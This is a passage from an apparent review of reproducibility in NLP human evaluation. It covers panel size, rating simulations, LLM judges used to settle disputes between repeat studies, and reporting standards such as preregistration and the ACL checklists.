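Comparing CV* with the difficulty ratings that ReproHum's organisers made before the repeats would be a fairer test than judging which tasks were difficult after seeing the results.

### What a controlled comparison would need

As Belz and Thomson point out, design features can't explain why two repeats of the same design give different results. For eight experiments, researchers have compared each of two repeats separately with the original. In six of them, the two CV* values are between 14 and 21 points apart. For Yao and colleagues' readability ratings, the values are 4.79 and 25.85, although both repeats had five evaluators and used the same scale. The gaps in these six experiments are two to three times as large as the average difference between relative judgement and direct rating.

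To compare the two types of judgement fairly, researchers would use one set of outputs and one pool of evaluators. They would randomly assign each evaluator either to rate single outputs or to choose between pairs, and keep panel size and working time the same. They would then run each version with several new panels and measure how well panels using the same version agreed. They would also need to test several tasks, in case the results differ between, for example, summaries and dialogue. Rank agreement would be a better measure of success than CV*, which depends on the scale.

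If CV* varies as much between repeats as it has so far, researchers would need about 50 repeats of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 6.7 points. ReproHum's partners carried out only 34 repeats in total. For questions about panel size, researchers can calculate or simulate the results that many different panels would give, instead of running more repeats.

### How three evaluators can reverse a small lead

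Suppose that system A in the summarisation study would lead B by 0.2 points on average across all the readers who might have taken part. A's lead varies from reader to reader with a standard deviation of 0.5, so about a third of readers prefer B. If the team recruits three readers who give A leads of 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2, A wins by 0.23 points. If the three leads are 0.4, −0.1 and −0.5, B wins by 0.07.

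For a fixed set of texts, the variance of a panel's lead is:

variance = σₚ² / K + σₑ² / R

Here K is the number of evaluators and σₚ is the spread of their personal leads, 0.5 in this example. R is the number of times somebody rates both systems' summaries of an article, and σₑ is the remaining variation in one such pair of ratings, say 1.2 points. If the leads follow a normal distribution, different designs give these results:

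| Design | Pairs of ratings | Chance that a panel puts B ahead (%) | Chance that two panels disagree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 people rate 40 articles each | 120 | 26 | 38 |
| 3 people rate 400 articles each | 1,200 | 25 | 37 |
| 10 people rate the same 40 articles each | 400 | 12 | 21 |
| 30 people rate the same 40 articles each | 1,200 | 2 | 4 |
| 120 people rate one article each | 120 | 5 | 9 |

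Giving the same three people ten times as much work hardly helps, because their personal preferences stay the same. Spreading 120 pairs of ratings over 120 people reduces the risk of a reversal from 26 to 5 per cent without adding any ratings. This may be one reason large crowdsourced panels had a lower CV*, even when only three people judged each item. In practice the gain would be smaller if people who rate only one article are less practised or less careful.

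The assumed spread of preferences is realistic for at least one experiment. In the three studies of Yao and colleagues' system, panels of five evaluators rated it 0.63, 0.35 and 0.71 points higher than PAQ. These differences vary about as much as would be expected with a σₚ of 0.5.

The number of evaluators needed depends mainly on the size of the lead. If every evaluator rates all 40 articles, the team would need about four evaluators to keep the risk of a reversal below 5 per cent for a true lead of 0.5 points, nine for 0.3, 20 for 0.2 and 78 for 0.1. Halving the lead roughly quadruples the number needed. Under these assumptions, the panel of three typical of current papers is large enough only for leads of about half a point or more.

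Small panels also exaggerate the differences they detect. Dhar and colleagues cite Card and colleagues (2020) for this point and for the lower statistical power of small samples (their chance of detecting a real difference). In the example, the lead found by a panel of three has a standard error of 0.31, so it must exceed 0.6 points, three times the true lead, to be statistically significant. Only about one panel in ten would find a difference that large. If the team published its study because of that result, a repeat would probably find a much smaller lead.

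Low power can also inflate stable ranking probability, a measure Riley and colleagues proposed in 2024. It penalises only reversals of significant differences, so an evaluation too small to find any significant differences gets a perfect score. A high value therefore means little unless the evaluation also has enough power.

### Simulations with more items or more evaluators

Researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology and Google have used simulations to study how best to divide a fixed number of human responses. They simulated a somewhat different kind of evaluation, in which people label items, for example as toxic or harmless, and researchers check which of two models better matches the human labels.

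Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, fitted statistical distributions to real datasets and used them to simulate human responses. They generated model A's responses from the same distribution and added noise for model B, so they knew A was better. They then varied the number of items and the number of responses per item to see when a significance test would detect the difference.

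Homan and colleagues found that five to ten responses per item were often not enough. When they measured the distance between a model's average response and the average human response, they needed at least 25 responses per item, even with 1,000 items. When they instead counted the items on which one model came closer than another to the human responses, adding items helped more than adding responses.

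*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to categorical data. One simulation used a fixed total of 2,500 responses, modelled on a dataset of toxic comments, to compare two ways of scoring models. Accuracy is the share of items on which a model's most common response matches the most common human response. Total variation measures how far the distribution of a model's responses is from the distribution of human responses.

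| Responses per item | Items | A ahead on accuracy (%) | A ahead on total variation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 86 | 86 |
| 5 | 500 | 70 | 78 |
| 10 | 250 | 65 | 77 |
| 25 | 100 | 56 | 77 |
| 100 | 25 | 41 | 82 |
| 250 | 10 | 23 | 87 |

When the metric is accuracy, collecting more responses per item makes the comparison between models A and B less reliable. A majority vote among many responses removes most of the noise in B, so B's votes match the human votes almost as often as A's do. With only ten items, the two models probably also tie often, which would explain why A can be ahead less than half the time. When the metric is total variation, one response per item did about as well as 250, and intermediate numbers did worse.

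Korn and Welty (2026) advise in *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for a wider audience, that reliable results often need more than ten people per item. For majority-vote accuracy, they recommend more items instead. The significance tests in *Forest vs Tree* support the general advice better than the percentages in the table do. On the same toxicity data, total variation needed the fewest responses, 1,000, with 120 per item.

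These numbers do not apply directly to ratings of generated text. Homan and colleagues explain how to adapt their method by modelling the ratings that each system's outputs receive, but do not try it. *Forest vs Tree* also does not check its results against newly collected data, because gathering enough responses would have cost too much.

### When the same people rate many items

Both simulations treat the responses to different items as independent, as if a new person answered each time. In most human evaluations, the same people judge many items, and someone who is strict about one is likely to be strict about the next. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters, using a dataset of 350 chatbot conversations that had all been judged for safety by the same 123 people.

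They repeatedly drew random samples of conversations and people from this dataset. In one version they drew new people for each conversation, and in the other they kept the same people throughout. As before, model A matched the human responses, while model B had errors in 20 per cent of its responses. Pandita and colleagues tried totals of up to 50,000 responses and looked for the smallest that gave a significant difference:

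| Measure | New people for each item | Same people throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Items on which A is closer | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| Accuracy | 25,000 | More than 50,000 |

A significance test that ignores who gave each rating will therefore often make a result look more certain than it is. In the summarisation example, if readers on average liked A and B equally but individual preferences still varied by 0.5 points, a test that treated the 120 pairs of ratings from three people as independent would find a significant difference about 45 per cent of the time, instead of the correct 5 per cent.

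The effect size in Pandita and colleagues' study may not be typical, since all three datasets concern unsafe, toxic or offensive language, on which people often disagree. The researchers also had to sample the same people repeatedly to simulate larger panels. Few public datasets would allow a broader test, which requires many responses per item and a record of who gave each one.

### Disagreement as information

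So far, reproductions have aimed to match an average or a majority vote. Some researchers object that this treats disagreement between people as error. Korn and Welty criticise the idea that every input has one right label, and Dhar and colleagues cite Fleisig and colleagues (2024) among those who argue that some items are ambiguous. On this view, disagreement over a text provides information about the text or its readers, and averaging the ratings loses that information.

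Suppose half of readers give a blunt summary a 5 and half give it a 2, while everyone gives another summary a 3 or a 4. Both summaries can average 3.5, but a developer might want to offer the first only to readers who like blunt summaries. CV* and rank agreement would not show this difference. If an original study found the split and a repeat found general agreement, CV* would still be 0 as long as both averages were 3.5.

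This objection affects what a repeat should compare, but researchers can still test reproducibility by checking whether a new panel gives a similar distribution of ratings, just as they do for the average. This requires far more people per text. If a population is evenly split on a yes-or-no question, a panel of three will be unanimous a quarter of the time. The share answering yes will differ by an average of 31 percentage points between two panels of three, 18 points between two panels of ten, and 8 points between two panels of 50. Three evaluators per text can show how much people disagree across a large set of texts, but not whether they disagree about a particular one.

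A test of this kind also needs a clear description of whose opinions the panel is supposed to represent. If the original study asked students and the repeat asked retired teachers, their ratings might differ even though both studies were sound. D3code, one of the datasets in these simulations, contains judgements from 4,309 people in 21 countries, balanced by gender and age. A repeat team could recruit a similar sample from that description, but not from a paper that mentions only "three annotators". Homan and colleagues note that significance tests do not detect a sample that fails to represent the intended population, so a large panel does not solve this problem.

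Evaluators can disagree because of vague instructions, a confusing form or careless work, as well as real differences of opinion. Asking the same people again after some time is one way to tell these apart. Readers who prefer blunt summaries should give similar ratings both times, while people who were guessing will often change their answers. Belz and Kow's evaluators did not always repeat their ratings, which suggests that at least part of the disagreement in such evaluations is noise.

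## Language models as a check when repeats disagree

Two repeats of the same evaluation, one by Loakman and Lin and the other by Gao and colleagues, contradicted each other on human-written fact-checking justifications. When this happens, the scores alone do not show which panel was more typical. In *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, Huidrom and Belz (2025) tested whether LLM judges could help settle such disagreements.

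### Giving models the human instructions

The idea came from a companion paper, *Ask Me Like I'm Human*, in which Huidrom and Belz (2025) gave language models the instructions written for human evaluators, word for word, to avoid designing a new prompt for each task. They tested this on texts from 17 sources that people had already rated. The average scores from three models correlated with the average human scores at 0.93 to 0.97 on three criteria about content, but only at 0.76 and 0.78 on two about form. The paper concludes that human instructions worked better than conventional prompts in every case, but shorter prompts did slightly better on the two form criteria.

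The companion paper also covered Puduppully and Lapata's basketball summaries, where the Chicago and Tilburg repeats had contradicted each other. The models' results matched Chicago's. Huidrom and Belz then extended the test to two more experiments with conflicting repeats, using eight open-weight models with 7 to 104 billion parameters. They put the models into groups the same size as the number of human evaluators per item. Each prompt reproduced the original evaluation form as text, and the researchers calculated each group's scores the same way as the human scores.

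| Experiment and criterion | Groups of models | Correlation with original | With the repeat that agreed | With the repeat that disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atanasova and colleagues, coverage | 3 | 0.84 to 0.99 | 0.87 to 0.98 | −0.66 to 0.01 |
| Feng and colleagues, informativeness | 9 | 0.89 to 0.97 | 0.94 to 0.98 | −0.15 to 0.06 |
| Puduppully and Lapata, coherence | 2 | 0.96 to 0.98 | 0.98 to 0.99 | −0.63 to −0.55 |
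| Puduppully and Lapata, conciseness | 2 | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.90 to 0.94 | −0.62 to −0.48 |
| Puduppully and Lapata, grammar | 2 | 0.70 to 0.83 | 0.81 to 0.93 | 0.13 to 0.36 |

The groups also agreed strongly with each other: correlations were at least 0.75 and usually above 0.9. Huidrom and Belz conclude that if several different models agree with each other and with one human study, but clearly disagree with the other, the study the models agree with is probably more reliable.

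Some of these correlations depend heavily on one source of texts. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, the original evaluators and all nine groups of models scored the human-written meeting summaries much higher than any system's. Without those summaries, the groups' correlations with the original evaluation fall to between 0.21 and 0.57, while the original and the repeat that agreed with it still correlate at 0.88. The models still agree least with the other repeat, but their scores are little help in comparing the six systems.

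Huidrom and Belz suspect that an error in the repeat of Feng and colleagues' experiment separated the scores from their texts, since those scores are unrelated to all the others. For the Tilburg repeat, they suggest that a bug may have reversed the signs of the scores, but the published figures don't fit this explanation well. Tilburg's coherence and conciseness scores for the four sources other than the template program correlate with the original scores at about 0.75, and reversing the signs would make this about −0.75. Only the template program's scores disagree badly with the original, so its texts would be the first thing to check.

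### Three disputed studies in ReproNLP 2025

Belz and colleagues turned the check into a standard procedure for the 2025 shared task. It uses as many models as there were people judging each item, and makes only necessary changes to the human instructions, such as removing the consent form. In the prompt, the researchers describe the rating scale in words and tell the model to put its answer between two tags. If a program can't find the answer there, they look at a random 10 per cent of each model's outputs and write further rules for extracting answers. They replace any answers that are still missing with random ones.

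They applied this procedure to three evaluations in which a repeat had disagreed with the original:

| Evaluation | Models compared with | Mean CV* | Pearson's r | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August and colleagues, errors found by both evaluators | Original | 24.42 | 0.98 | 3 of 3 |
| | Repeat | 53.13 | −0.16 | 1 of 3 |
| Gu and colleagues, overall quality | Original | 30.86 | 1 | 1 of 1 |
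| | Mille and Lorandi | 12.90 | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| | Junker | 32.99 | −1 | 0 of 1 |
| Reif and colleagues, meaning preservation | Original | 34.17 | 0.70 | 10 of 15 |
| | Repeat | 16.13 | 0.33 | 9 of 15 |

In August and colleagues' fact check, the models ranked the systems in the same order as the original evaluation, whereas the new human evaluators had found almost no difference between them. Both models found an error in 25 per cent of definitions from August and colleagues' system, 35 per cent of GeDi's and 85 per cent of DExperts'. Under the looser rule, which needs only one evaluator to find an error, the models' rates were 68, 75 and 98 per cent. These rates follow the original order but are closer to the repeat's rates (CV* of 13.41) than to the original's (CV* of 35.18).

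The gap between the two rules shows that the two models disagreed on 43 per cent of the definitions from August and colleagues' system, 40 per cent of GeDi's and 13 per cent of DExperts'. Neither pair of people disagreed on more than 27 per cent of any system's definitions. The models' ranking of DExperts as worst seems fairly reliable, but their ranking of the other two is much less so.

The result for Gu and colleagues' medical summaries is weaker than the table suggests. The models gave MemSum an average rank of 1.33 and NeuSum 1.35, where lower is better, so MemSum won only two more comparisons than it lost in every 100. Junker's repeat, which the check counts as the one that disagrees, put NeuSum ahead by 0.03.

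Belz and colleagues draw no conclusion from the models' ratings of Reif and colleagues' rewritten sentences, because the models' ranking was slightly closer to the original study's but their scores were closer to the repeat's. The paraphrase system, which ranked first in the original study and last in the repeat, got 65.8 from the models, about halfway between its two human scores. The models' scores did support the original paper's main comparison, since adding examples to the prompt gained 19.8 points, slightly more than in either human study.

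Belz and colleagues assume that a human study is more likely to be right if the models strongly agree with it and with each other, but they do not treat a study as faulty just because the models disagree with it. Their overview gives only one combined set of model scores for each evaluation, so readers can't check whether the models agree with each other. It also doesn't name the models or report how many answers were random.

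### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

Language models trained on similar data by similar methods may make the same mistakes. Their agreement on a ranking may therefore be weaker evidence than agreement among independent judges, who would be unlikely to arrive at the same wrong ranking.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this on a task with 100 human labels per item, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is:

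effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models from seven families had a ρ of 0.39, so they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine gave the same answer, it matched the human majority 90.9 per cent of the time. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time.

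Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested small open-weight models from some of the same families as those in Huidrom and Belz's check, and found a ρ of 0.21. If that value applied to the check, a group of three models would be worth about two independent votes. The nine groups for Feng and colleagues' experiment would be worth only about three in total, because each combines four of the same six models. One of the groups for Atanasova and colleagues' experiment contained two models derived from Llama. That group is probably worth even less, since *SynthAVE* (2026) found a ρ of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them.

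More capable models would not necessarily solve this problem. Hossain and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were right about 92 per cent of the time on one benchmark. Their errors were correlated (ρ = 0.56), so their three votes were equivalent to only 1.4 independent ones. Such models would probably give better answers than the older ones, but agreement among them would add little to a single model's answer.

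These correlations concern errors on individual items, whereas the check compares averages for whole systems. Averaging over many texts removes errors that help one system as often as another, but not a shared bias towards a style that one system uses more than the others. For example, if all the models give higher scores to long, smooth summaries, they will all favour the system that writes them.

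*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) found such shared preferences when it compared five LLM judges with three people who had rated answers in eight Indian languages. The judges' ratings of whether the language was acceptable correlated with each other about as well as the people's did (0.36 in both cases), but the correlation between judges and people was only 0.21. Judges' and people's ratings of task quality, which had requirements that anyone could verify, correlated at 0.42, close to the 0.47 between people. Averaging more judges brought the scores closer to the judges' shared view, not to the human one.

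Huidrom and Belz's rule partly guards against this, because the models must also agree with a human study. However, when two human studies of only a few systems contradict each other, one may match the models' shared preference by chance.

It is also still unclear how much the check adds. In all six evaluations with two repeats, the models' results matched the two human studies that already agreed with each other, so a majority vote would have given the same answer. In the fact check, which had one repeat, the models' results matched the original. Their results have not yet clearly favored a repeat over its original. Perhaps the originals were right each time, but the same pattern could arise if the models had been trained on some of the texts.

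The human-written texts are the most likely to have been in the models' training data. The fact-checking justifications come from the website PolitiFact, and the meeting summaries from a collection published in 2005. A model may rate a text more highly because it is familiar, and where the human-written texts ranked was central to both disputes. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) name such leakage as a general risk of testing judges on existing datasets. Neither of Huidrom and Belz's papers tests for it.

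### When a panel has a good reason to differ

Huidrom and Belz suggest that models may come closer than a small panel to the whole population's judgement, because models are trained on so much text. But the people who wrote that text may not be the readers whose opinion a study is meant to measure. If two panels represent different groups of readers, a model's agreement with one panel does not make the other panel's ranking wrong.

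Panels can also differ in how they prepared. Onderková, Lango and colleagues (2025) point out in *ReproHum #0669-08* that Reif and colleagues' original evaluators were professional annotators who first rated ten practice examples and could ask questions about the instructions. The repeat used crowdworkers, who had no practice session. This could matter a great deal, because evaluators had to ignore a deliberate change in a sentence's tone while judging whether it kept its meaning. Like the crowdworkers, the models had only the written instructions, which may be the reason if their scores are closer to the repeat's.

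Bavaresco and colleagues compared the judgments of 11 models with human judgments on 20 datasets. On graded scales, every model correlated better with non-experts than with experts. If a panel of experts and a panel of crowdworkers disagree, models may therefore tend to agree with the crowdworkers, regardless of which panel is right. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o and an official examining committee both marked answers that language models had written for a Polish legal examination. They gave similar marks for style, but GPT-4o largely overlooked the legal and logical weaknesses that the committee found.

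### How much judges vary

A language model that judges well on one task may be useless on another. In Bavaresco and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o's chance-corrected agreement with people was 0.84 on whether a response followed its instructions and −0.24 on whether a conversation was safe. No model was best for every quality, so they recommend checking a model against human ratings for each new task.

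Those models date from 2024, but newer ones show a similar pattern. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro judge legal analyses. On labels for whether something had occurred, each model matched people 96 to 98 per cent of the time. On comprehensiveness, which resembles the coverage criterion in the fact-checking study, the models agreed with each other far more than three people did (α = 0.41, compared with 0.09). Yet each model's scores correlated with the average human score at only 0.16 to 0.33. These correlations may be low partly because the three people agreed so little that their average is a very noisy standard.

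The choice of model can also change the result. In *ReplicatorBench* (2026), scores from GPT-4o and GPT-5 for the same work correlated at only 0.40.

Even a single model can give different answers when it repeats a judgement. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open-weight judges three times each with the same prompts and settings. When choosing the better of two conversations, the most consistent judge, Qwen 3, gave the same answer in all three runs only 61 per cent of the time. Consistency also depends on the quality being judged. *Swiss-Knife* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.98 between two rounds of scores for harmfulness, but 0.27 for helpfulness. *ViDR* (2026), however, found that repeated scores for long research reports were stable on every criterion.

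Huidrom and Belz ran every prompt three times, but with almost all the randomness switched off, so the runs would have given nearly the same answers. Switching off randomness makes a check easier to repeat but not more accurate. When Haldar and Hockenmaier did so in a test of factual consistency, agreement with human labels fell slightly for all three models. Taking the majority answer from three runs with the randomness left on raised agreement.

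### Checking people with judges that people validated

Since researchers validate LLM judges against human evaluations, using a judge to decide which human evaluation to trust risks circular reasoning. Belz and colleagues point out that few researchers check whether those human evaluations are reproducible. Haldar and Hockenmaier add that existing datasets do not show whether the human evaluators would have given the same ratings twice.

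Huidrom and Belz argue that their check avoids the problem because it has a built-in test of reliability, the models' agreement with one of the human studies. But the dispute is about which of those studies to trust. It would be circular to trust the models because they agree with the original study, and then trust the original because the models agree with it. Bavaresco and colleagues also warn that people and models can agree because they have similar biases.

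Testing the models first on evaluations that several human panels have already reproduced can avoid this circularity. ReproHum has some, such as Hosking and Lapata's paraphrases, which three panels ranked in the same order. If the models produced a different order, there would be little reason to trust them in a dispute about a similar task. If they matched the panels on many such evaluations, including some with texts too new to be in their training data, their agreement with one side of a dispute would be stronger evidence. The 2025 overview reports model scores only for disputed evaluations. Most of this test would require no new evaluators, because the outputs and the human scores already exist.

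## Proposals for new studies, and whether practice is changing

Most proposals for improving human evaluation apply earlier than a check with language models, which comes too late to repair a badly run study. The proposals cover the steps from choosing a quality criterion to publishing the ratings. Nearly all the evidence for them is indirect. Most would have caught a mistake found in a real study, but no trial seems to have compared studies that follow a proposal with studies that don't.

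### Standard names for criteria

Belz and colleagues proposed QCET (Quality Criteria for Evaluation Taxonomy), a standard set of 111 criteria, so that a name like "fluency" has only one meaning. Each criterion has a definition, examples from published papers and model questions for evaluators. Belz and colleagues extended the 71 criteria from Howcroft and colleagues' survey to 92, then looked for gaps using 120 randomly chosen papers from 2022 to 2024. They found 455 uses of criteria in those papers but needed to add only 19 entries, nearly all from automatic metrics, so the list probably covers most of what human evaluators judge.

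A researcher finds the right entry by answering three questions:

- Do evaluators judge the output alone, or against the input, a reference text or something outside the system, such as a user's task?
- Is the criterion a matter of correctness, goodness or a feature?
- Does it concern the form of the text, its content or both?

Novikova and colleagues, for example, reported scores for "naturalness", but asked evaluators whether a native speaker could have produced the text. That question concerns the text alone, involves no countable errors and covers both form and content, so it falls under QCET's entry "native speaker likeness". QCET uses "naturalness" only for whether a text suits its context.

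The summarisation team would find that its label, "informativeness", was misleading. In QCET, that term means a property of the text alone, but the team asked how well a summary covers the main points of an article, which nobody can judge without the article. "Relevance to input" would be a closer entry, and choosing it would also remind the team to make sure that students read the articles.

The main drawback is the time it takes to learn the system. *QCET*, by Belz, Mille and colleagues, describes the earlier list of criteria as unwieldy and hard to learn, and offers an interactive browser instead. Even with good coverage, two researchers may not pick the same entry. Annotators rarely did so with the earlier list, so the new taxonomy needs a similar test.

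### Committing to a plan

Few NLP researchers preregister their studies (put a dated plan on record before collecting data), according to *TypedCSIP* (2026), a paper on detecting conflicts between Chinese laws.

In *Common Flaws*, Thomson and colleagues recommend preregistration mainly to prevent improvised decisions, such as which evaluators to exclude. A team can still preregister a bad rule, but it can't choose the rule after seeing how it affects the results. Preregistration also shows readers which choices were deliberate. In one experiment that Thomson and colleagues examined, the researchers hadn't shuffled the items, although their files suggested they had considered it. Without a plan, outsiders can't tell whether they decided against shuffling or forgot.

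Preregistration takes little extra writing, since a good paper needs most of the same information. Settling the analysis before seeing any ratings is harder. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026), a speech transcription study with a strict plan, fixed its hypotheses and analysis code in advance and later confirmed that the change under test had taken place. A human evaluation could similarly check that evaluators saw the right system's texts.

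The same paper notes that researchers disagree about how well preregistration suits exploratory work. A preregistered study can still include unplanned analyses, as long as the authors label them as unplanned.

### Tests before the first rating

Thomson and colleagues suggest writing a short program to check the items before evaluators see them. In a comparison of systems, it could confirm that the outputs differ, which would have caught the command that used the second system's file twice. Because two systems sometimes produce the same text, as Gu and colleagues' did, a warning when the outputs match for every article would work better than a ban on duplicates.

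They also want a second researcher to check all code, either by reviewing it or by writing another version and comparing the results. A second version would probably have exposed the program that kept only one factual mistake per sentence, because the two totals would have differed. Writing everything twice takes a lot of work, so a small team might do it only for the script that calculates the scores.

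Menus are the simplest way to prevent badly entered ratings. If the form has a separate menu for each sentence, nobody can type two scores for a text with three sentences. Menus take almost no work to add, though they can't stop someone from choosing the wrong number.

A pilot, a small trial run of the whole study, can reveal problems the researchers did not think to test for. According to Thomson and colleagues, it almost always leads to improvements. For the summarisation study, the team could have two students rate ten summaries each to check whether the instructions and the form make sense. The team would have to pay the students, and should leave their ratings out of the results if the design changes afterwards. The team would also learn very little from such a small pilot about whether A is better than B.

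### Running a study from scripts

Thomson and Belz (2024), in *(Mostly) Automatic Experiment Execution for Human Evaluations of NLP Systems*, propose defining the whole procedure in advance and automating as much of it as practical. They divide an evaluation into steps that each take files as input and produce new files: selecting the outputs, showing them to people, collecting and checking the responses, and calculating the results. A person can still do some steps if the instructions are clear enough for a good administrator to follow.

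This makes it possible to rehearse the study with made-up responses. Thomson and Belz demonstrate such a dummy run on a planned evaluation of three sources of text, in which 90 people would each rate 36 texts:

| Made-up ratings | Difference between sources | Krippendorff's α |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Not significant (p = 0.64) | 0.01 |
| Always 2, 3 or 4, depending on the source | Significant (p < 0.001) | 1.00 |
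| Spread around 2, 3 or 4 with a standard deviation of 1 | Significant (p < 0.001) | 0.40 |

The first two rows show that the analysis finds a difference when there is one and not otherwise. The third row shows a problem with the plan itself. Thomson and Belz required an α of at least 0.67 for even tentative conclusions, but α is only 0.40 here, even though the sources are a full point apart and the test detects this easily. A team that saw this in a rehearsal could reconsider the threshold before recruiting anyone.

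The summarisation team could rehearse its study in the same way. It creates 360 ratings in which every summary from A gets 4, every one from B gets 3 and every one from C gets 2. It then compares what the scripts produce with what they should produce:

| Check | Expected | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries per system | 40 | 40 |
| Summaries per student | 60 | 60 |
| Ratings per summary in the response file | 3 | 3 |
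| Averages for A, B and C | 4, 3 and 2 | 4, 3 and 2 |
| Ratings used for each average | 120 | 40 |

The last row reveals a bug. The script stores each rating under the summary's number, so a new rating overwrites the previous one. The averages are right only because all the made-up ratings for a system are the same. With real ratings, the team would have published scores based on a third of its data. The rehearsal would not reveal that students were about to see B's summaries labelled as C's, because the made-up ratings depend only on the label, so the test on the items would have to catch that error.

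Scripts take time to write and can still contain mistakes, like the wrong file name in Thomson and colleagues' example. Thomson and Belz demonstrated the method with placeholder texts and no real evaluators, which shows that it is feasible but not how many errors it prevents.

They also examined 20 papers from ReproNLP 2024, all by authors who had shared materials with the organisers. Only four came with the system inputs, the outputs and the method for selecting items. Twelve included the evaluators' responses, but only four of those also included the code that turned responses into results. None of the papers that had excluded responses recorded how, and 13 left it unclear whether exclusion was part of the study.

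### Reporting, release and correction

Thomson and colleagues recommend that authors publish, by default, anonymised responses and the code that processes them. This would let readers find wrong figures and unusual exclusion rules. The best evidence for this benefit is Carlisle's study of medical trials. Authors have to remove identifying codes and get evaluators' consent to the release, but this is easier than searching for lost files years later. Using a script to write the paper's tables also prevents copying errors.

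For the paper itself, *Illusions of the Gold Standard* recommends at least one paragraph that covers the essentials. The summarisation team's might read:

> Six students, none of them authors, rated 120 summaries (three systems, 40 articles) for relevance to input, which we defined as how well a summary covers the main points of the article. Each student read one page of instructions with two worked examples and then rated 60 summaries from 1 to 5, so each summary received three ratings. We recruited the students by email, paid them £12 an hour and excluded no ratings. Each system's score is the mean of its 120 ratings. The appendix contains the instructions, the form, the anonymised ratings and the agreement between students.

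This takes up less than a quarter of a page and tells a repeat team most of what it would otherwise have to guess. But a short paragraph can still mislead. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* offers a description of its own coding as a model, and there gives the coders' agreement on yes-or-no questions as 73 per cent (κ = 0.54). The paper's methods section gives 81 per cent (κ = 0.51). The model paragraph also omits that the five coders worked on separate batches of papers, so a reader might assume that all five read every paper.

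Kunilovskaya and colleagues call for similar standards for evaluations that use a language model as the judge. They want authors to report the exact model and version, the prompts, the settings and how they validated the results.

Errors will still get into print, and NLP has no standard way to correct them. Thomson and colleagues say that good medical journals attach discussion forums to papers and expect authors to answer. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, allows comments after publication, but nobody monitors them. TACL published an erratum for one reporting error, but the ACL's archive still had only the uncorrected paper when Thomson and colleagues wrote about it. Linking corrections to papers would take editors some time, and it would help only if somebody had found the errors, which usually requires the data.

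### What the conferences required in 2026

Authors submit papers for the ACL's main conferences through a shared system, ACL Rolling Review (ARR). They must complete the Responsible NLP Checklist and include a section on limitations. ARR can reject a paper without review if its checklist is incorrect, incomplete or misleading.

The ACL Rolling Review checklist has five questions about human annotators. Authors say whether they reported:

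- the full text of the instructions
- recruitment and payment
- consent
- approval by an ethics board
- basic demographic and geographic characteristics

Authors may answer "no" if they give a reason, and a "no" is not grounds for rejection. None of the five questions covers how many people rated each item, how the criterion was defined, whether there was a pilot, which responses were excluded or whether the ratings were released, so a paper can satisfy the checklist and still omit details that another team would need to repeat the evaluation. By contrast, the minimum that Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend includes the number of annotators per item, their training and quality control.

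ACL Rolling Review asks reviewers to check whether a paper gives enough detail to reproduce its experiments, and whether the authors validated any LLM judge they rely on. Reviewers don't have to run code or read appendices, though a fifth of the papers covered in *Illusions of the Gold Standard* described their human evaluation only in an appendix.

The most important recent change is that the completed Responsible NLP checklists of accepted papers are made public, starting with EMNLP 2025 (ACL Rolling Review, *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*, 2025). Anyone can now compare the answers with the paper. Large surveys of reporting practice end in 2025, so they can't yet show whether publishing the checklists makes authors more careful.

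The further rules that ARR introduced in October 2026 deal with the shortage of reviewers, not human evaluation. Requirements can be looser outside the ACL. IJCAI, a general AI conference, encourages authors to share code and data but does not strictly require it if reviewers believe the results are reproducible in principle.

### What researchers say

Thomson, Reiter and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility*, surveyed 149 researchers in 2022, near the start of ReproHum, and another 149 in 2024, after it had ended. Both groups had 125 researchers in NLP and 24 in other areas of machine learning, and the same proportion of students. The 31 questions covered attempts to repeat research, obstacles, and respondents' habits and opinions.

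In 2024, 120 of the 149 respondents had tried to reproduce some part of other people's research in the previous five years. Of these, three always got broadly the same results, 47 frequently did and 56 sometimes did. Of the 108 respondents who had run a human evaluation, only 36 had tried to repeat their own or someone else's, and 26 of those 36 had trouble getting full details of the design.

The published changes make it possible to work out the 2022 figures:

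| Answer | 2022 (%) | 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Had run a human evaluation in the past five years | 69 | 72 |
| Of those, had tried to repeat one | 27 | 33 |
| Of those, found some conditions impossible to recreate | 39 | 61 |
| Always make their data available | 43 | 37 |
| Are happy with how their field handles reproducibility | 17 | 9 |
| Have commented on reproducibility as a reviewer | about 66 | 56 |

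None of these changes is statistically significant. With 149 people in each survey, a figure near 50 per cent would have to change by about 11 percentage points to be significant. The largest change in the table, from 11 of 28 people to 22 of 36, is based on much smaller groups.

Thomson and colleagues therefore also combined the answers into three broader measures. Two colleagues decided whether each possible answer counted for or against each measure. They practised on three questions together and then each coded about half of the answers, so there is no check on whether they would have made the same decisions. Research activity on reproducibility and awareness of its importance rose significantly. Steps to make one's own work reproducible also increased, but not significantly.

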